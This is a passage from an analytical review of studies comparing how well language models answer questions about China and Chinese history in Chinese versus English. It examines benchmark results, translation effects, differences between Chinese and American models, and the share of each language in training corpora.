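The overall net gap of +0.48 therefore depends on which models are in the sample, and +0.28 is the better guide for users of American or European models. Each gap also measures only the difference between the same model's scores in two languages. A China-built model could have a large gap because it answers questions about China very well in Chinese or because it answers them poorly in English. Telling which is true requires the models' actual scores, which the next section compares.

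### Models adapted to one language

If weak language ability hides a model's knowledge, further training in the language should reveal it. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing each of five models that developers had trained further for Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic with the average general model in the same language.

| Adapted model | Language | Change in proficiency gap | Change in net gap | Change in knowledge-access gap |
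|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krikri-8B | Greek | +0.33 | +0.65 | +0.32 |
| Meltemi-7B | Greek | +0.30 | +0.74 | +0.44 |
| Bielik-Minitron-7B | Polish | +0.25 | +0.64 | +0.40 |
| PersianMind | Persian | +0.34 | +0.18 | −0.16 |
| AceGPT-v2-8B | Arabic | +0.52 | +0.36 | −0.16 |

All five had a positive net gap, meaning they answered local questions better in the local language than in English. Their proficiency gaps shrank but stayed negative. The knowledge-access gap grew for Greek and Polish and fell slightly for Persian and Arabic. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the Greek and Polish training added cultural knowledge, while the Persian and Arabic training mainly improved the models' command of the language.

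The results don't fully support that conclusion. A gap can also grow because a model has become worse in English, which sometimes happens when developers train it further on another language. The comparison is also with other models rather than with the same model before adaptation. None of the five models was adapted to Chinese, which has less to gain because its proficiency gap is already one of the smallest.

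### What translation could do to the result

The calculation assumes that a question is equally difficult in both languages. If translation makes questions harder, the Rasch model counts the effect as lower ability. This matters because the questions about China were translated from Chinese into English and the general ones from English into Chinese, and the models did better on each set in its original language.

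Let d be the average amount by which translation into English makes the questions about China harder, and e the amount by which translation into Chinese makes the general questions harder. Then:

measured net gap = true net gap + d

measured knowledge-access gap = true knowledge-access gap + d + e

Both errors inflate the knowledge-access gap. To explain all of the +0.92, d and e would have to average 0.46, enough to lower a model's chance of answering a question correctly from 50% to 39%. That would be a large effect for translations that native speakers had approved. The net gap is less robust. For models built outside China, a d of 0.28 would remove the advantage of Chinese, and an error of that size would lower the chance only from 50% to 43%.

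Some information about Chinese culture is likely to be lost in English. The Jin dynasty that reunified China in 280 and the Jin dynasty that took the north from the Song in 1127 have different characters in their Chinese names but the same English spelling. Chinese given names also lose information in pinyin, the standard spelling in Latin letters, because men and women share many spellings. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) puts the ceiling for guessing gender correctly from pinyin at 79.7%, in a sample of 10,000 chosen to include many ambiguous spellings. A faithful translation can still lose such clues, so a check for mistakes would not find the problem.

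Translation can also reveal answers. The Chinese name of the Chongyang festival means "double yang", but its usual English name, the Double Ninth Festival, contains the date, the ninth day of the ninth lunar month.

The direct evidence is limited. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) used 103 models to estimate the difficulty of 400 Global-MMLU questions separately in seven languages, including Chinese. After they allowed for some languages being harder overall, 31.8% of the questions still shifted in difficulty relative to English. The average shift was 1.50, enough to change a 50% chance of a correct answer to 18% or 82%. Difficulty was less stable for questions outside science and medicine, which suggests that questions about history and culture may be particularly affected.

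This shows that the assumption fails for many individual questions, but not that the average gap is wrong. Across 1,000 questions, shifts in opposite directions largely cancel out. A shift shared by most questions would bias the gap, but Dhar and colleagues removed shared shifts to find the unusual items. They also studied questions translated from English, not Chinese questions translated into English.

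*Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that spelling Chinese names in Latin letters does little harm by itself. Replacing the English names in English prompts with Chinese ones changed accuracy by only about 1%. However, the names were incidental to the facts the models had to recall, whereas a question about which emperor a minister served depends on recognising the minister's name.

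Memorised test questions could have the same effect as lost clues. CMMLU and the original MMLU are both public, so a model may have seen some of their questions and answers during training, in Chinese for CMMLU and in English for MMLU. The model would then do better in each test's original language, and the calculation would count that advantage as access to knowledge.

Guessing is a smaller problem. Suppose a model knows the answers to 50% of the questions in English and 40% in Chinese, and guesses among four options on the rest. It will score 62.5% and 55%, and the gap on the Rasch scale will shrink from −0.41 to −0.31. If guessing shrinks one of the two gaps more than the other, the subtraction is no longer exact. But guessing would not turn a lead for English into a lead for Chinese.

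### Short answers about everyday life

Ying and colleagues asked for short answers to their everyday questions, 500 about China and 500 about the United States, instead of offering multiple choices. The eight models averaged 8.8 points higher in Chinese than in English on the questions about China. They scored 15.7 points higher in Indonesian than in English on questions about Indonesia, but 0.95 points lower in Persian than in English on questions about Iran. They did best in English on questions about the United States.

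The same study contains a rough check on Zhang and colleagues' separation of the two effects. Three of its smaller models also took a translated version of MMLU:

| Model | MMLU, English | MMLU, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 64.4% | 54.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 73.4% | 64.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 60.8% |

All three models scored about 10 points lower in Chinese. The average loss is 0.44 in log-odds, the same as the proficiency gap in the larger study. The exact match is a coincidence, since the models and the method differ. But in both independent tests, models of this kind did worse on general exams and better on questions about China in Chinese than in English.

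Ying and colleagues also looked for an explanation inside two of the models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They recorded which neurons, the small computing units in a model's layers, were most active while it answered. They then calculated what share of the neurons active in Chinese had not been active for the same question in English:

share = neurons active only in Chinese ÷ all neurons active in Chinese

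In both models, the share was higher for questions about China than for matching questions about the United States. Ying and colleagues interpret this as a sign that asking in Chinese gives the model access to knowledge it does not fully use in English. The finding is consistent with that idea but does not establish it, because they recorded the neurons while the model was answering, and an answer naming a Chinese dish or school exam may differ more between the two languages than one naming an American sports team. A stronger test would be to switch off the neurons specific to Chinese and see whether answers about China became worse. They switched neurons off only to decide how many to count.

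The short-answer format removes the help that answer options provide, but it does not solve the translation problem, because the questions about China were again written first in Chinese. The English answers also have to match a translated list of accepted answers. A Chinese food can have several English names, and a model may lose the point for using one that is not on the list. Zhang and colleagues also object that the questions are templates adapted to each country and may not reflect how people write about their own culture. Their exam questions avoid this problem but are biased toward the answers that local textbooks give.

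### What models mention when they write freely

*MAKIEval* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of freely written text, appears to reach the opposite conclusion, reporting that models show stronger cultural awareness in English. Seven models responded in 13 languages to prompts such as "Write a short text (around 50 words) about a person from China having dinner." The other topics were drinks, clothing, books, music and transport. Each model wrote 500 texts per prompt.

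GPT-4o-mini then picked out the dishes, authors, songs and other items in each text, and a program looked them up in Wikidata. Wikidata gives each concept one identifier for all languages, so Kung Pao chicken counts as the same dish under its English and its Chinese name. The measure that matters most here is cultural specificity:

cultural specificity = items associated with the country ÷ all items found

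If a text about a Chinese dinner mentions rice, soup, tea and Kung Pao chicken, and Wikidata associates only the last with China, the score is 0.25.

Zhao and colleagues also used neutral prompts that mention no country and measured how much the score rose when the prompt named one. For China, the score rose more in English than in Chinese for all seven models, but the Chinese texts started higher. A Chinese prompt for a text about someone having dinner already tends to produce Chinese food, so adding "from China" changes less. Once the prompt names China, average specificity is almost the same in both languages, at 0.162 in Chinese and 0.167 in English.

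*MAKIEval* shows that naming China in the prompt increases Chinese content more in English than in Chinese, but it does not show that English prompts produce more Chinese content. When the user doesn't name the country, prompts in Chinese produce more. Local languages also produced more variety across the study, with an average of 26.5 different items compared with 23.6 in English.

The scores are weak evidence of knowledge in the sense used in the other two studies. A text gets credit for mentioning a Chinese dish even if it describes the dish wrongly, and the program ignores any item it cannot find in Wikidata. Writing fifty words about dinner also requires much less knowledge than writing an account of the Ming examinations, because a model can use a few famous examples that it knows equally well in both languages.

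*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (Li and Shi, 2026) comes closer to testing knowledge in free writing. Li and Shi asked 36 models, 16 of them Chinese, to say what they knew about a person, tool or other named subject in about 150 words. An LLM judge gave credit only for answers with at least one specific, correct fact not given in the question. When they repeated the test for 240 subjects with the question in Chinese, the share of models that recognised the subjects changed by no more than 0.04 in any group. Models had seemed to do better in Chinese at first, but Li and Shi found that the Chinese answers were longer and did not show more knowledge. The subjects come largely from science and technology, where no advantage for Chinese is expected. A single correct fact is also a low bar, so the test would miss a difference in how much a model knows.

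### How far the results fit together

| | Zhang and colleagues | Ying and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose an answer | Give a short answer | Write about 50 words |
| Subject | History, law, customs and more | Everyday life | Food, clothing, music and more |
| What earns credit | The correct option | A match with accepted answers | Any item associated with China |
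| Result for China | Chinese better | Chinese better by 8.8 points | Almost no difference |

The studies conflict much less than their main conclusions suggest. In both tests with right and wrong answers, models do better on questions about China when asked in Chinese. In the writing test, which does not check correctness, neither language has an advantage once the prompt names the country. A model may answer difficult questions about China better in Chinese and still easily name a Chinese dish in English.

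*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) tested how well models estimate the way people in different societies judge everyday behaviour. For 16 societies, prompts in the local language reduced the error modestly, by 0.02 to 0.11 points on the rating scale. In a further test that combined four societies with four languages, prompts in languages other than English sometimes made the models distinguish more sharply between societies, but the sharper distinctions were not consistently more accurate. A Chinese prompt could similarly make an answer sound more Chinese without making it more correct.

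Chinese is probably the better language for short factual questions about China. The evidence is strongest for China-built models, whose net gap of +1.07 is probably too large to be explained by translation alone. For other models, the advantage is small enough that imperfect translation could account for much of it. The +0.92 for knowledge access is best treated as an upper estimate, because lost clues and memorised questions both raise it.

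None of this shows that a Chinese essay on Chinese history will be more accurate than an English one. To write an essay, a model must recall facts without being given answer options, choose which facts to use and connect them over several hundred words. Zhang and colleagues warn that models may access knowledge differently in open-ended writing.

To separate the effect of knowledge from that of translation, researchers could take questions about China first written in English, for example for a university course, translate them into Chinese, and compare the results with those for questions first written in Chinese. If models still did better in Chinese, neither clues lost in translation nor memorised Chinese questions could explain it. If they did better in English, the language the questions were first written in would matter more than the culture they covered.

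## How Chinese and American models differ on Chinese history

The large net gap of China-built models could mean that they know Chinese history unusually well in Chinese or that they answer badly in English. Asking models from both countries the same questions in Chinese gives a partial answer. Models from Chinese companies usually score higher, so their advantage in Chinese is real. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro matches the best of them, and scores vary far more within each country than between the two countries' averages.

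### A benchmark written by historians

*Can LLMs Act as Historians?* tests 18 models on ProHist-Bench. Historians wrote the benchmark's 400 questions from 125 archives, books and papers on the imperial examinations. Of these questions, 90 ask for the definition of a term, 150 for facts (such as how Qing inspectors prevented cheating at the entrance), 120 for historical reasoning, and 40 for an essay like one an examination candidate would have written.

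The benchmark has two main scores. BERTScore uses a language model to measure how similar an answer's words are in meaning to those of a reference answer. The rubric score counts how many of the historians' criteria the answer meets. There are 10,891 criteria, about 27 per question, each with its own points:

rubric score = (points earned − penalty points) ÷ all points available

An answer earns 2 points for a correct definition, 3 for an expected fact, 4 for a conclusion backed by evidence, and 5 for an account of what different scholars think. It loses 5 points for an invented source or a misunderstood core term, 3 for converting a reign year to the wrong Western year or quoting a classical text without a citation, and 1 for chatty language. If a question is worth 60 points and an answer earns 21 but includes one invented source, its score is 16/60, or 27 on a scale of 100. Scores below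 zero count as zero.

BERTScore was nearly useless for comparing the models, because all those that completed the test scored between 70 and 75. Meta's Llama-4-Scout scored slightly higher than Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, 72.7 to 72.5, although their rubric scores were 2.7 and 28.1. An answer can use the right vocabulary for the examinations but contain almost none of the facts a historian expects.

DeepSeek-R1 graded the answers because, of six candidate judges, its scores agreed most closely with historians' scores (a correlation of 0.77 on 50 sampled answers). The tested models also included a version of DeepSeek-R1, so that version's high score calls for some caution.

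The essay task asks the model to write as an examination candidate. It must write an eight-legged essay, a form with a prescribed sequence of opening sections, on a line from a Confucian classic. It must also avoid characters from the names of emperors, as real candidates had to. An essay loses 40 points for departing from the style of the period and 60 for breaking an examination rule, so one forbidden character lowers a score of 85 out of 100 to 25. People also make mistakes with dates. A sample question in the paper equates the 46th year of the Qianlong reign with 1749 instead of 1781.

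### Results on the imperial examinations

The first two score columns cover definitions, facts and reasoning. The last column shows the share of criteria for period style and composition that a model's essays met.

| Model | Developer | Plain prompt | Analytical prompt | Essay criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 26.7 or 29.3 | 31.0 | 87% |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | 28.1 | 34.7 | 85% |
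| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 26.9 | 26.6 | 81% |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | 17.7 | 25.1 | 91% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | OpenAI | 14.1 | 19.9 | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 13.0 | 26.0 | 87% |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 10.8 | 13.4 | 51% |
| Llama-4-Scout | Meta | 2.7 | 4.6 | 60% |

Gemini's score is 26.71 in the main results but 29.29 in the detailed results. The higher score is more plausible because Gemini scored 29.6, 31.9 and 27.5 on the three kinds of question, and an average cannot be lower than all of its parts. Gemini ranks first with 29.29 but falls behind Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 with 26.71.

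Whichever value is right, the paper's conclusion that Chinese models are superior needs qualifying, because Google is an exception. The nine Chinese models average about 20, and the eight American models that completed the test average about 15. The best model from each of the four Chinese developers scored between 23 and 28, while no model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta scored above 15.

The essays show no clear difference between Chinese and American models. Qwen3-Max had the best overall essay score, 87.08, but Claude and GPT-5.2 met more of the period criteria than DeepSeek-R1 did. Nearly every model, including Llama-4-Scout, managed the prescribed opening sections. Writing in an old form evidently requires much less historical knowledge than explaining how the examinations worked.

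About 20 history professors and doctoral students took part in a comparison with the models. Those working from memory averaged 29.3, so a score below 30 is better than it looks. Gemini 3 Pro scored 34.2 and Qwen3-235B scored 34.0. Historians who could consult books scored 60.7, well ahead of every model.

### What the models got wrong

The most common failing was leaving out facts. Gemini supplied 26% of the facts on the historians' lists, DeepSeek-R1 24%, gpt-oss-120b 11% and Llama-4-Scout 3%. Models often gave a correct general definition but omitted the names of particular punishments or the date at which an official title changed.

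Some models also mixed up dynasties, treating the *huishi*, or metropolitan examination, a term that became standard under the Ming and Qing, as the same thing as the *shengshi* of the Tang and Song. The models were weakest at handling scholarly disagreement. Even the best model, Zhipu's GLM-4.6, met only 23% of the criteria for presenting different views, and most models met 12% or less. The historians had first tried to draft the reference answers with language models, but gave up because the models misread terms and supplied the wrong subject where a classical sentence leaves it out.

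How much a model includes depends partly on the request. The analytical prompt in the table asked for what happened, why, when, where, how and who was involved. It doubled Claude's score to 26.0, slightly above Qwen3-Max's. Claude must already have had much of the missing knowledge but left it out by default. But most Chinese models gained from the prompt too, and the gap between the Chinese and American averages grew from about 5 points to 6.5.

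Giving every model passages from Chinese Wikipedia did not close the gap either. The Chinese models averaged 24 and the American ones 17. This is only weak evidence that lack of knowledge is not the sole cause, because an encyclopedia contains little of the specialist detail these questions require.

### A quiz on traditional culture

ProHist-Bench covers one institution in depth. *The performances of the Chinese and U.S. Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader and easier test, in which six Chinese and four American models answered 629 questions on Chinese culture without web search or extended reasoning.

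American models scored lower than Chinese models on all three types of question, by 6.5 percentage points on 456 multiple-choice questions, 10.7 points on 144 fill-in-the-blank questions and 16.4 points on 29 short-answer questions. Liu and colleagues write that the first two gaps are "bigger" than the third, which contradicts their own figures.

The largest gap, 16.4 points, is also the least reliable. It comes from 29 questions, so it amounts to fewer than five answers per model. GPT-5.1, which makes up a quarter of the American average, answered only 6 correctly, while Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, answered 24. If GPT-5.1 had answered 18 correctly, the American average would have been 10 points higher.

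Some of its errors were clear. When asked for three poems about the winter solstice, it included one about the Cold Food Festival, which falls in spring, and Liu Zongyuan's "River Snow", which is about a fisherman in winter. Other answers were marked wrong for more debatable reasons. Two researchers marked Claude wrong on the origin of the imperial calendar because its answer was too brief. Grok 4 described the eight-legged essay as a Ming examination format with roots in the Song, but lost the point for adding that the first Ming emperor had promoted it. The first two graders disagreed on that answer, and a third decided against it.

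American models did worst on literary classics, poetry and famous figures, but on the 89 history questions their error rate was around 7%, only slightly higher than that of the Chinese models. The two groups therefore perform almost equally well on general quiz questions about Chinese history, and the clear differences appear on questions at the level of ProHist-Bench.

As with CMMLU, models may have memorised some of the questions, which come from a public collection linked to a 2018 university competition. Kimi-K2 got every multiple-choice and fill-in question right.

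### Writing and reading Classical Chinese

Chinese historians work from sources in Classical Chinese, the language of most Chinese texts before the twentieth century. *Fùxì* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models understand and write it. The knowledge questions cover facts such as who wrote a book or where a line of verse comes from. In the writing tasks, models complete a couplet and compose a *ci*, a poem with a set pattern of line lengths and tones.

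| Model | Reading | Knowledge | Couplets | *Ci* poems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.0 | 35.7 | 89.6 | 55.3 |
| Qwen-Max | 86.3 | 54.5 | 96.6 | 25.7 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 84.5 | 59.5 | 19.2 | 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85.2 | 49.4 | 65.4 | 60.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.3 | 32.1 | 28.0 | 42.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.3 | 7.6 | 8.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, further trained on Chinese | 53.5 | 8.0 | 44.8 | 0.7 |

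These models date from 2024, but they show the same split as the examination essays. GPT-4o was far behind the leading Chinese models on knowledge. It traced 24% of lines of verse to their source, compared with 58% for Qwen-Max, and reconstructed half as many poems from modern paraphrases. But it had the highest average score on the two writing tasks. Those scores measure only form (a couplet passes if its second line has the right number of characters), so they do not show that GPT-4o writes better poetry.

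The last two rows come close to a controlled experiment, because both models start from the same American base but one has a vocabulary adapted to Chinese and additional pretraining on Chinese text. The adapted model's couplets improved greatly, but its knowledge hardly changed. Zhao and colleagues describe clear improvements on every task, yet the share of books the adapted model assigned to the correct dynasty fell from 9% to 3%. More Chinese text can evidently improve a model's Chinese writing without adding much to its knowledge of China, at least at this size.

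### Heritage texts and tables of historical data

Two further studies compare models by origin, and neither supports a simple ranking of countries. *An Investigation into Value Misalignment in LLM-Generated Texts for Cultural Heritage* (Bu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested five small models on 1,066 tasks about heritage around the world. GPT-4o and a team of heritage professionals checked the answers for eight kinds of fault, from wrong dates to one-sided accounts, and found at least one in over 65% of the texts. One answer, for example, firmly identified the Erlitou site with the Xia dynasty, although archaeologists disagree about this.

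The French Mistral-7B did slightly better than the others, the American Llama-3-8B did worst, and the three Chinese models, Qwen-7B, Baichuan2-7B and Yi-6B, came in between. The sample questions are in English, so the study probably measures answers in English and is weak evidence about answers in Chinese. The model files that Bu and colleagues link to are base models, without post-training, which may explain why the most common fault was an answer that did not address the question.

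In *Monitoring Historical Cultural Hacking in Large Language Models*, Celli and Samal asked three Chinese and three American models to produce a table covering Iran, the United States, China, Russia and France. The models had to code each country's population, territory, social structure and basis of elite power every 50 years from 1600 to 2000. The prompt was in English, and each model answered once.

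Chinese models tended to describe elites as relying on force, while American models pointed more to wealth and managing opinion. The Chinese models made 24 errors, such as placing the Qing dynasty in 1600, compared with 5 for the American models. But 21 of the 24 came from one small model, Yi-1.5. The other Chinese models made 3 in total, and DeepSeek-R1 made none.

One pair of models casts doubt on the whole comparison by country. R1 1776, which counts as American, is a version of DeepSeek-R1 that the American company Perplexity trained further to remove Chinese censorship. The two models are otherwise almost identical, yet their codes for elite power correlated at only 0.34 and those for territory at 0.27. Removing political censorship should have little effect on how a model codes the size of France in 1750. Random variation between single answers is a likelier cause of the low correlations,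 and it could also have produced some of the differences between countries.

### Whether the same models lead in both languages

All the comparisons so far used one language at a time, but Li, Jiang and Liu (2025), researchers at the University of Hong Kong, ranked models in both. Their study in *AI Development and Innovation* tested 16 models in English and 14 in Chinese on general language tasks, school and university subjects, and safety. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo ranked first in English. Ernie Bot 4, from the Chinese company Baidu, ranked fifth in English but first in Chinese.

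In the Hong Kong rankings, as in the long-answer test by Ning and colleagues, the leader in English did not lead in Chinese, so an English ranking is a poor guide to which model is best in Chinese. The Hong Kong tests used different questions and judges for each language, so the rankings do not show that any model became worse when it switched languages. The Chinese test drew on entrance examinations from Chinese provinces and the English one on tests for American pupils, so each also favoured knowledge of one country's curriculum. History was only one of several school subjects, and safety made up 27% of the total.

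The models in these rankings are about three years old. Even the newest models in ProHist-Bench, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from 2025, so none of these figures covers the leading models of late 2026.

### What the developer's country stands for

The developer's country combines several influences, and at least four of them could affect these results: training text, model size, post-training and localisation.

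Researchers most often attribute the difference to training text. Liu and colleagues suggest it along with localisation, and *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* credits large Chinese corpora, but neither study measured any model's training data. Gemini's result means that an American company can reach the same level, and the adapted Llama shows that adding Chinese text is not always enough. The choice of texts a developer adds may matter more than the number.

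Model size is easier to check, at least for open models. Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 14, 32 and 235 billion weights scored 11.6, 13.9 and 28.1 on ProHist-Bench, a range three times the difference between the two countries' averages. The American open models in the test were also smaller than most of the Chinese ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion weights and DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion, so comparing them by country also compares them by size. gpt-oss-120b scored 10.8, close to the two smaller Qwen models. However, size does not explain everything. Llama-4-Scout, with 109 billion weights, did much worse than the 14-billion Qwen model, and Qwen3-Max, with over a trillion weights, scored 10 points lower than Qwen3-235B.

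Post-training affects the length of a model's answers, which can change its scores. Claude's score doubled under the analytical prompt, which shows how large this effect can be when graders count facts. A quiz grader can also penalise brevity by rejecting a short answer. During post-training, developers also set many of the refusals and political leanings that complicate questions about modern China.

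Localisation, or adapting a product to its market, could have produced the quiz's near-perfect scores on standard questions about festivals and poems. A company with mostly Chinese users has good reason to include Chinese school questions in its training and to have native speakers check the answers. Localisation overlaps with both training text and post-training, and none of the studies measured it separately.

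A researcher could separate these causes by adjusting statistically for size and training text, but that would require many independent developers whose models' size and training text are known. ProHist-Bench includes models from only four developers in each country. Seven of its nine Chinese models come from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and models from one company share much of their data and methods. The benchmark's list of models leaves the number of weights blank for Gemini 3 Pro, the most informative exception.

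## The amount and kind of training text in each language

Differences in training text are the usual explanation for why Chinese models do better on Chinese history, and they could also explain why a single model writes better in one language than in the other. The largest public web archive holds about nine times as much English as Chinese, and in recent experiments, facts that models learned in one language carried over very little to another. But the quality of an essay on the Ming examinations depends on how often the training text mentions those examinations, not on the total amount of text. Developers do not publish such counts, so the evidence comes from small experiments and the make-up of public corpora.

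### How often a fact appears

Counting every mention of a real event in trillions of tokens is rarely practical. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), Gaber, Dolev and colleagues therefore invented 2,048 facts, such as one about a company that sells silver-plated bicycles. They wrote varied documents about each fact in two languages and mixed them into the pretraining text, so that a fact appeared about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language. They then tested the models with multiple-choice questions. In models that learned only one language, accuracy started at chance and rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of mentions, so each further mention added less.

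With a curve like this, accuracy should drop first on rare events. The fall of the Qing dynasty appears so often in both languages that a model probably knows it in either, even if English has ten times as many mentions. But a model may know a provincial uprising well in a language with 200 mentions of it and have to guess in a language with 5. The natural disaster scores did not follow this pattern, since GPT-5's gap was widest for the most famous events, but the checker probably distorted them. The number of independent sources should matter too, because fifty separate accounts can outweigh a mistake in one of them, while fifty copies of one article repeat its wording and mistakes.

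For models trained on two languages, Gaber and colleagues estimated how much a mention in the other language is worth:

accuracy in language A = α + β_A × N_A + β_B × N_B

value of a mention in language B = 100 × β_B / β_A

N_A and N_B are the numbers of mentions in the two languages, and each β is the accuracy gained per mention. A value of 100% would mean the language of the source makes no difference. In models with 360 million weights, the value averaged over both directions was 0.9% for English and Arabic and 1.9% for English and Russian. In an English–Arabic model with 7 billion weights, it was 5.9%.

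If the 5.9% figure also held for Chinese, 1,000 English mentions of an event would count as much as 59 Chinese mentions when someone asks about it in Chinese. With 20 actual Chinese mentions, the total would be 79. Most of what the model could recall in Chinese would therefore come from English text, but the total would still be less than a tenth of the support available for a question in English.

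To find the cause, the researchers trained models on two copies of English that differed only in having separate sets of tokens. Facts from one copy did not help the models answer questions in the other, even with 7 billion weights. Replacing each Arabic word with the tokens of its English translation, while keeping Arabic word order and grammar, raised the value of a mention from 0.9% to 12.6%. When the researchers shuffled the dictionary so that word meanings no longer matched, the value fell to 3.0%. Chinese characters and English words also have separate tokens, so the same barrier probably exists between them, although the study did not test Chinese.

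A model that lacks text on a subject may still write about it. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model only on Classical Chinese and measured its perplexity on sentences about history. Perplexity is higher for text the model rates as less probable. The average was 31 for 92 real events and 75 for 92 invented ones. It was highest, at 133, for real people doing invented things, such as the poet Su Shi passing the imperial examination and then presenting the art of flying. The real sentences appeared in the corpus at most once, so the model had learned the connections from other passages. Yet it used phrases such as "I do not know" less often on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. Pretraining alone had not taught it to admit ignorance, though post-training can teach a model to do so.

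### English and Chinese shares

Most large public corpora start from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that a nonprofit has been building since 2008. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that 45.14% of Common Crawl's records were mainly in English and 5.19% in Chinese. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) gives similar shares, 42.1% and 5.6% of pages, and notes that 18.5% of the world's people speak English and 14.3% speak Chinese.

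Corpora derived from such archives vary much more. CulturaX (2024) contains 227 billion Chinese tokens out of 6.3 trillion, or 3.6%. The table adds three other collections and one model. The figures for mC4, an older Google corpus, come from *Training Bilingual LMs with Data Constraints in the Targeted Language* (2024). Those for HPLT 3.0, a European corpus of about 30 trillion tokens, come from *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) and the audit by Zhang, Tang and colleagues. *Infini-News* (2026) counts articles in Common Crawl's news archive, and the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent Korean model.

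| Text | Date of figures | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 2026 | 45% | 5.2% |
| Common Crawl's news archive | 2026 | 39% | 1.2% |
| mC4 | 2024 | 43% | 0.6% |
| HPLT 3.0 | 2025 | 55% | 10% |
| A.X K2, first stage of pretraining | 2026 | 73% | 1.0% |

The low share of Chinese in the news archive matters for writing about recent history. The archive has 507 million articles in English and 15.6 million in Chinese, about a third as many as in Turkish. The high share of Chinese in HPLT 3.0 may partly reflect repetition. For most languages, Oepen and colleagues removed near-duplicates across all crawls, but for English, Russian and Chinese they removed them only within each crawl, so a page in those languages that stayed online for years can appear many times.

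Common Crawl may also miss much of the Chinese web. OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism*, an undated set of estimates from an observatory of online languages, puts Chinese at 19% of all web pages and English at 20%. On the million most visited sites, it puts Chinese at 2.8% and English at 22%. The 5% figure therefore describes only what Common Crawl collected, and the share of Chinese on the web as a whole depends heavily on which sites are counted.

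The totals help explain why models can write better in Chinese than in English about Chinese subjects. With English and Chinese text in a ratio of 45 to 5.2, a subject is mentioned equally often in both languages if its share of the Chinese text is about nine times its share of the English text. A minor Ming official may well exceed that threshold, but a battle between Japan and the United States probably does not. The same model could therefore have more information about the official in Chinese and more about the battle in English.

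### What developers disclose

Few developers say how much of each language they use. Meta reported that 8% of the training text for Llama 3.1, released in 2024, was not in English, which *Do Large Language Models Have an English Accent?* cites as a sign of English dominance. Out of 15 trillion tokens, that is about 1.2 trillion for all other languages combined. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 model releases with downloadable weights against 24 criteria. Only two releases met the criterion for language composition, for which Llama 2 received credit but Llama 3.1 did not. DeepSeek's total score fell from 6 for its first model to 3 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

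Alibaba reported that it trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages but did not give each language's share. It has not published even the total for the newer Qwen3.8, as *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) notes. The models of most interest here, those with strong results on Chinese history, therefore have no published figure for Chinese training text.

The share of Chinese text varies widely across the disclosed training mixtures. A.X K2 has one of the lowest shares, which falls from 1.02% in the first stage of pretraining to 0.21% in the last, while English rises to 90%. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used four English tokens for every Chinese one in its research models. *PoliLegalLM* (2026), a model for Chinese law and politics, used seven Chinese tokens for every three English ones, but only in a later round of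 training on 140 billion tokens.

### Where Chinese text comes from

Encyclopedias are a small part of any corpus but an important one for history. *Drop-Upcycling* (2025) describes an open Japanese corpus in which Wikipedia supplies 4.7 billion tokens in English and 0.8 billion in Chinese. The Chinese government has blocked the Chinese edition since 2015 and all editions since 2019, so people in mainland China have to get around the block to edit it. Many contributors live in Taiwan, Hong Kong or elsewhere outside the mainland. Mainland readers mostly use Baidu Baike, an encyclopedia run by the search company Baidu. It has many times more entries than Chinese Wikipedia but must follow Chinese censorship rules. A model that learns mainly from one encyclopedia may therefore learn about different events, and different accounts of them, than a model that learns mainly from the other.

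Chinese developers also have sources beyond web crawls. WanJuan, a corpus that Shanghai AI Laboratory used to train its InternLM models, includes encyclopedias, books, textbooks and examination questions. This text closely resembles the school and university questions that China-built models answer so well in Chinese. Training on it could give the models real knowledge, familiarity with the test format or, in the worst case, the test questions themselves.

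Much recent Chinese writing is hard to collect because it sits inside apps such as WeChat instead of on open websites. Common Crawl's crawler obeys websites' requests not to copy them and limits its load on each server, which leaves highly ranked sites underrepresented in general, according to the crawl statistics on Hugging Face. Older pages also vanish when their host closes. Tianya, once among the largest Chinese forums, went offline in 2023, and models can learn only from the parts that someone had already copied.

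The supply of text for earlier history is close to fixed. Chen and colleagues estimate that all digitised Classical Chinese amounts to 5 to 10 GB, which is at most 1% of the roughly 1 TB of Chinese text in one monthly Common Crawl archive. But the classical text is much richer in history. The main collection in their corpus has 15,687 texts, and histories make up 1.4 of its 4.9 GB.

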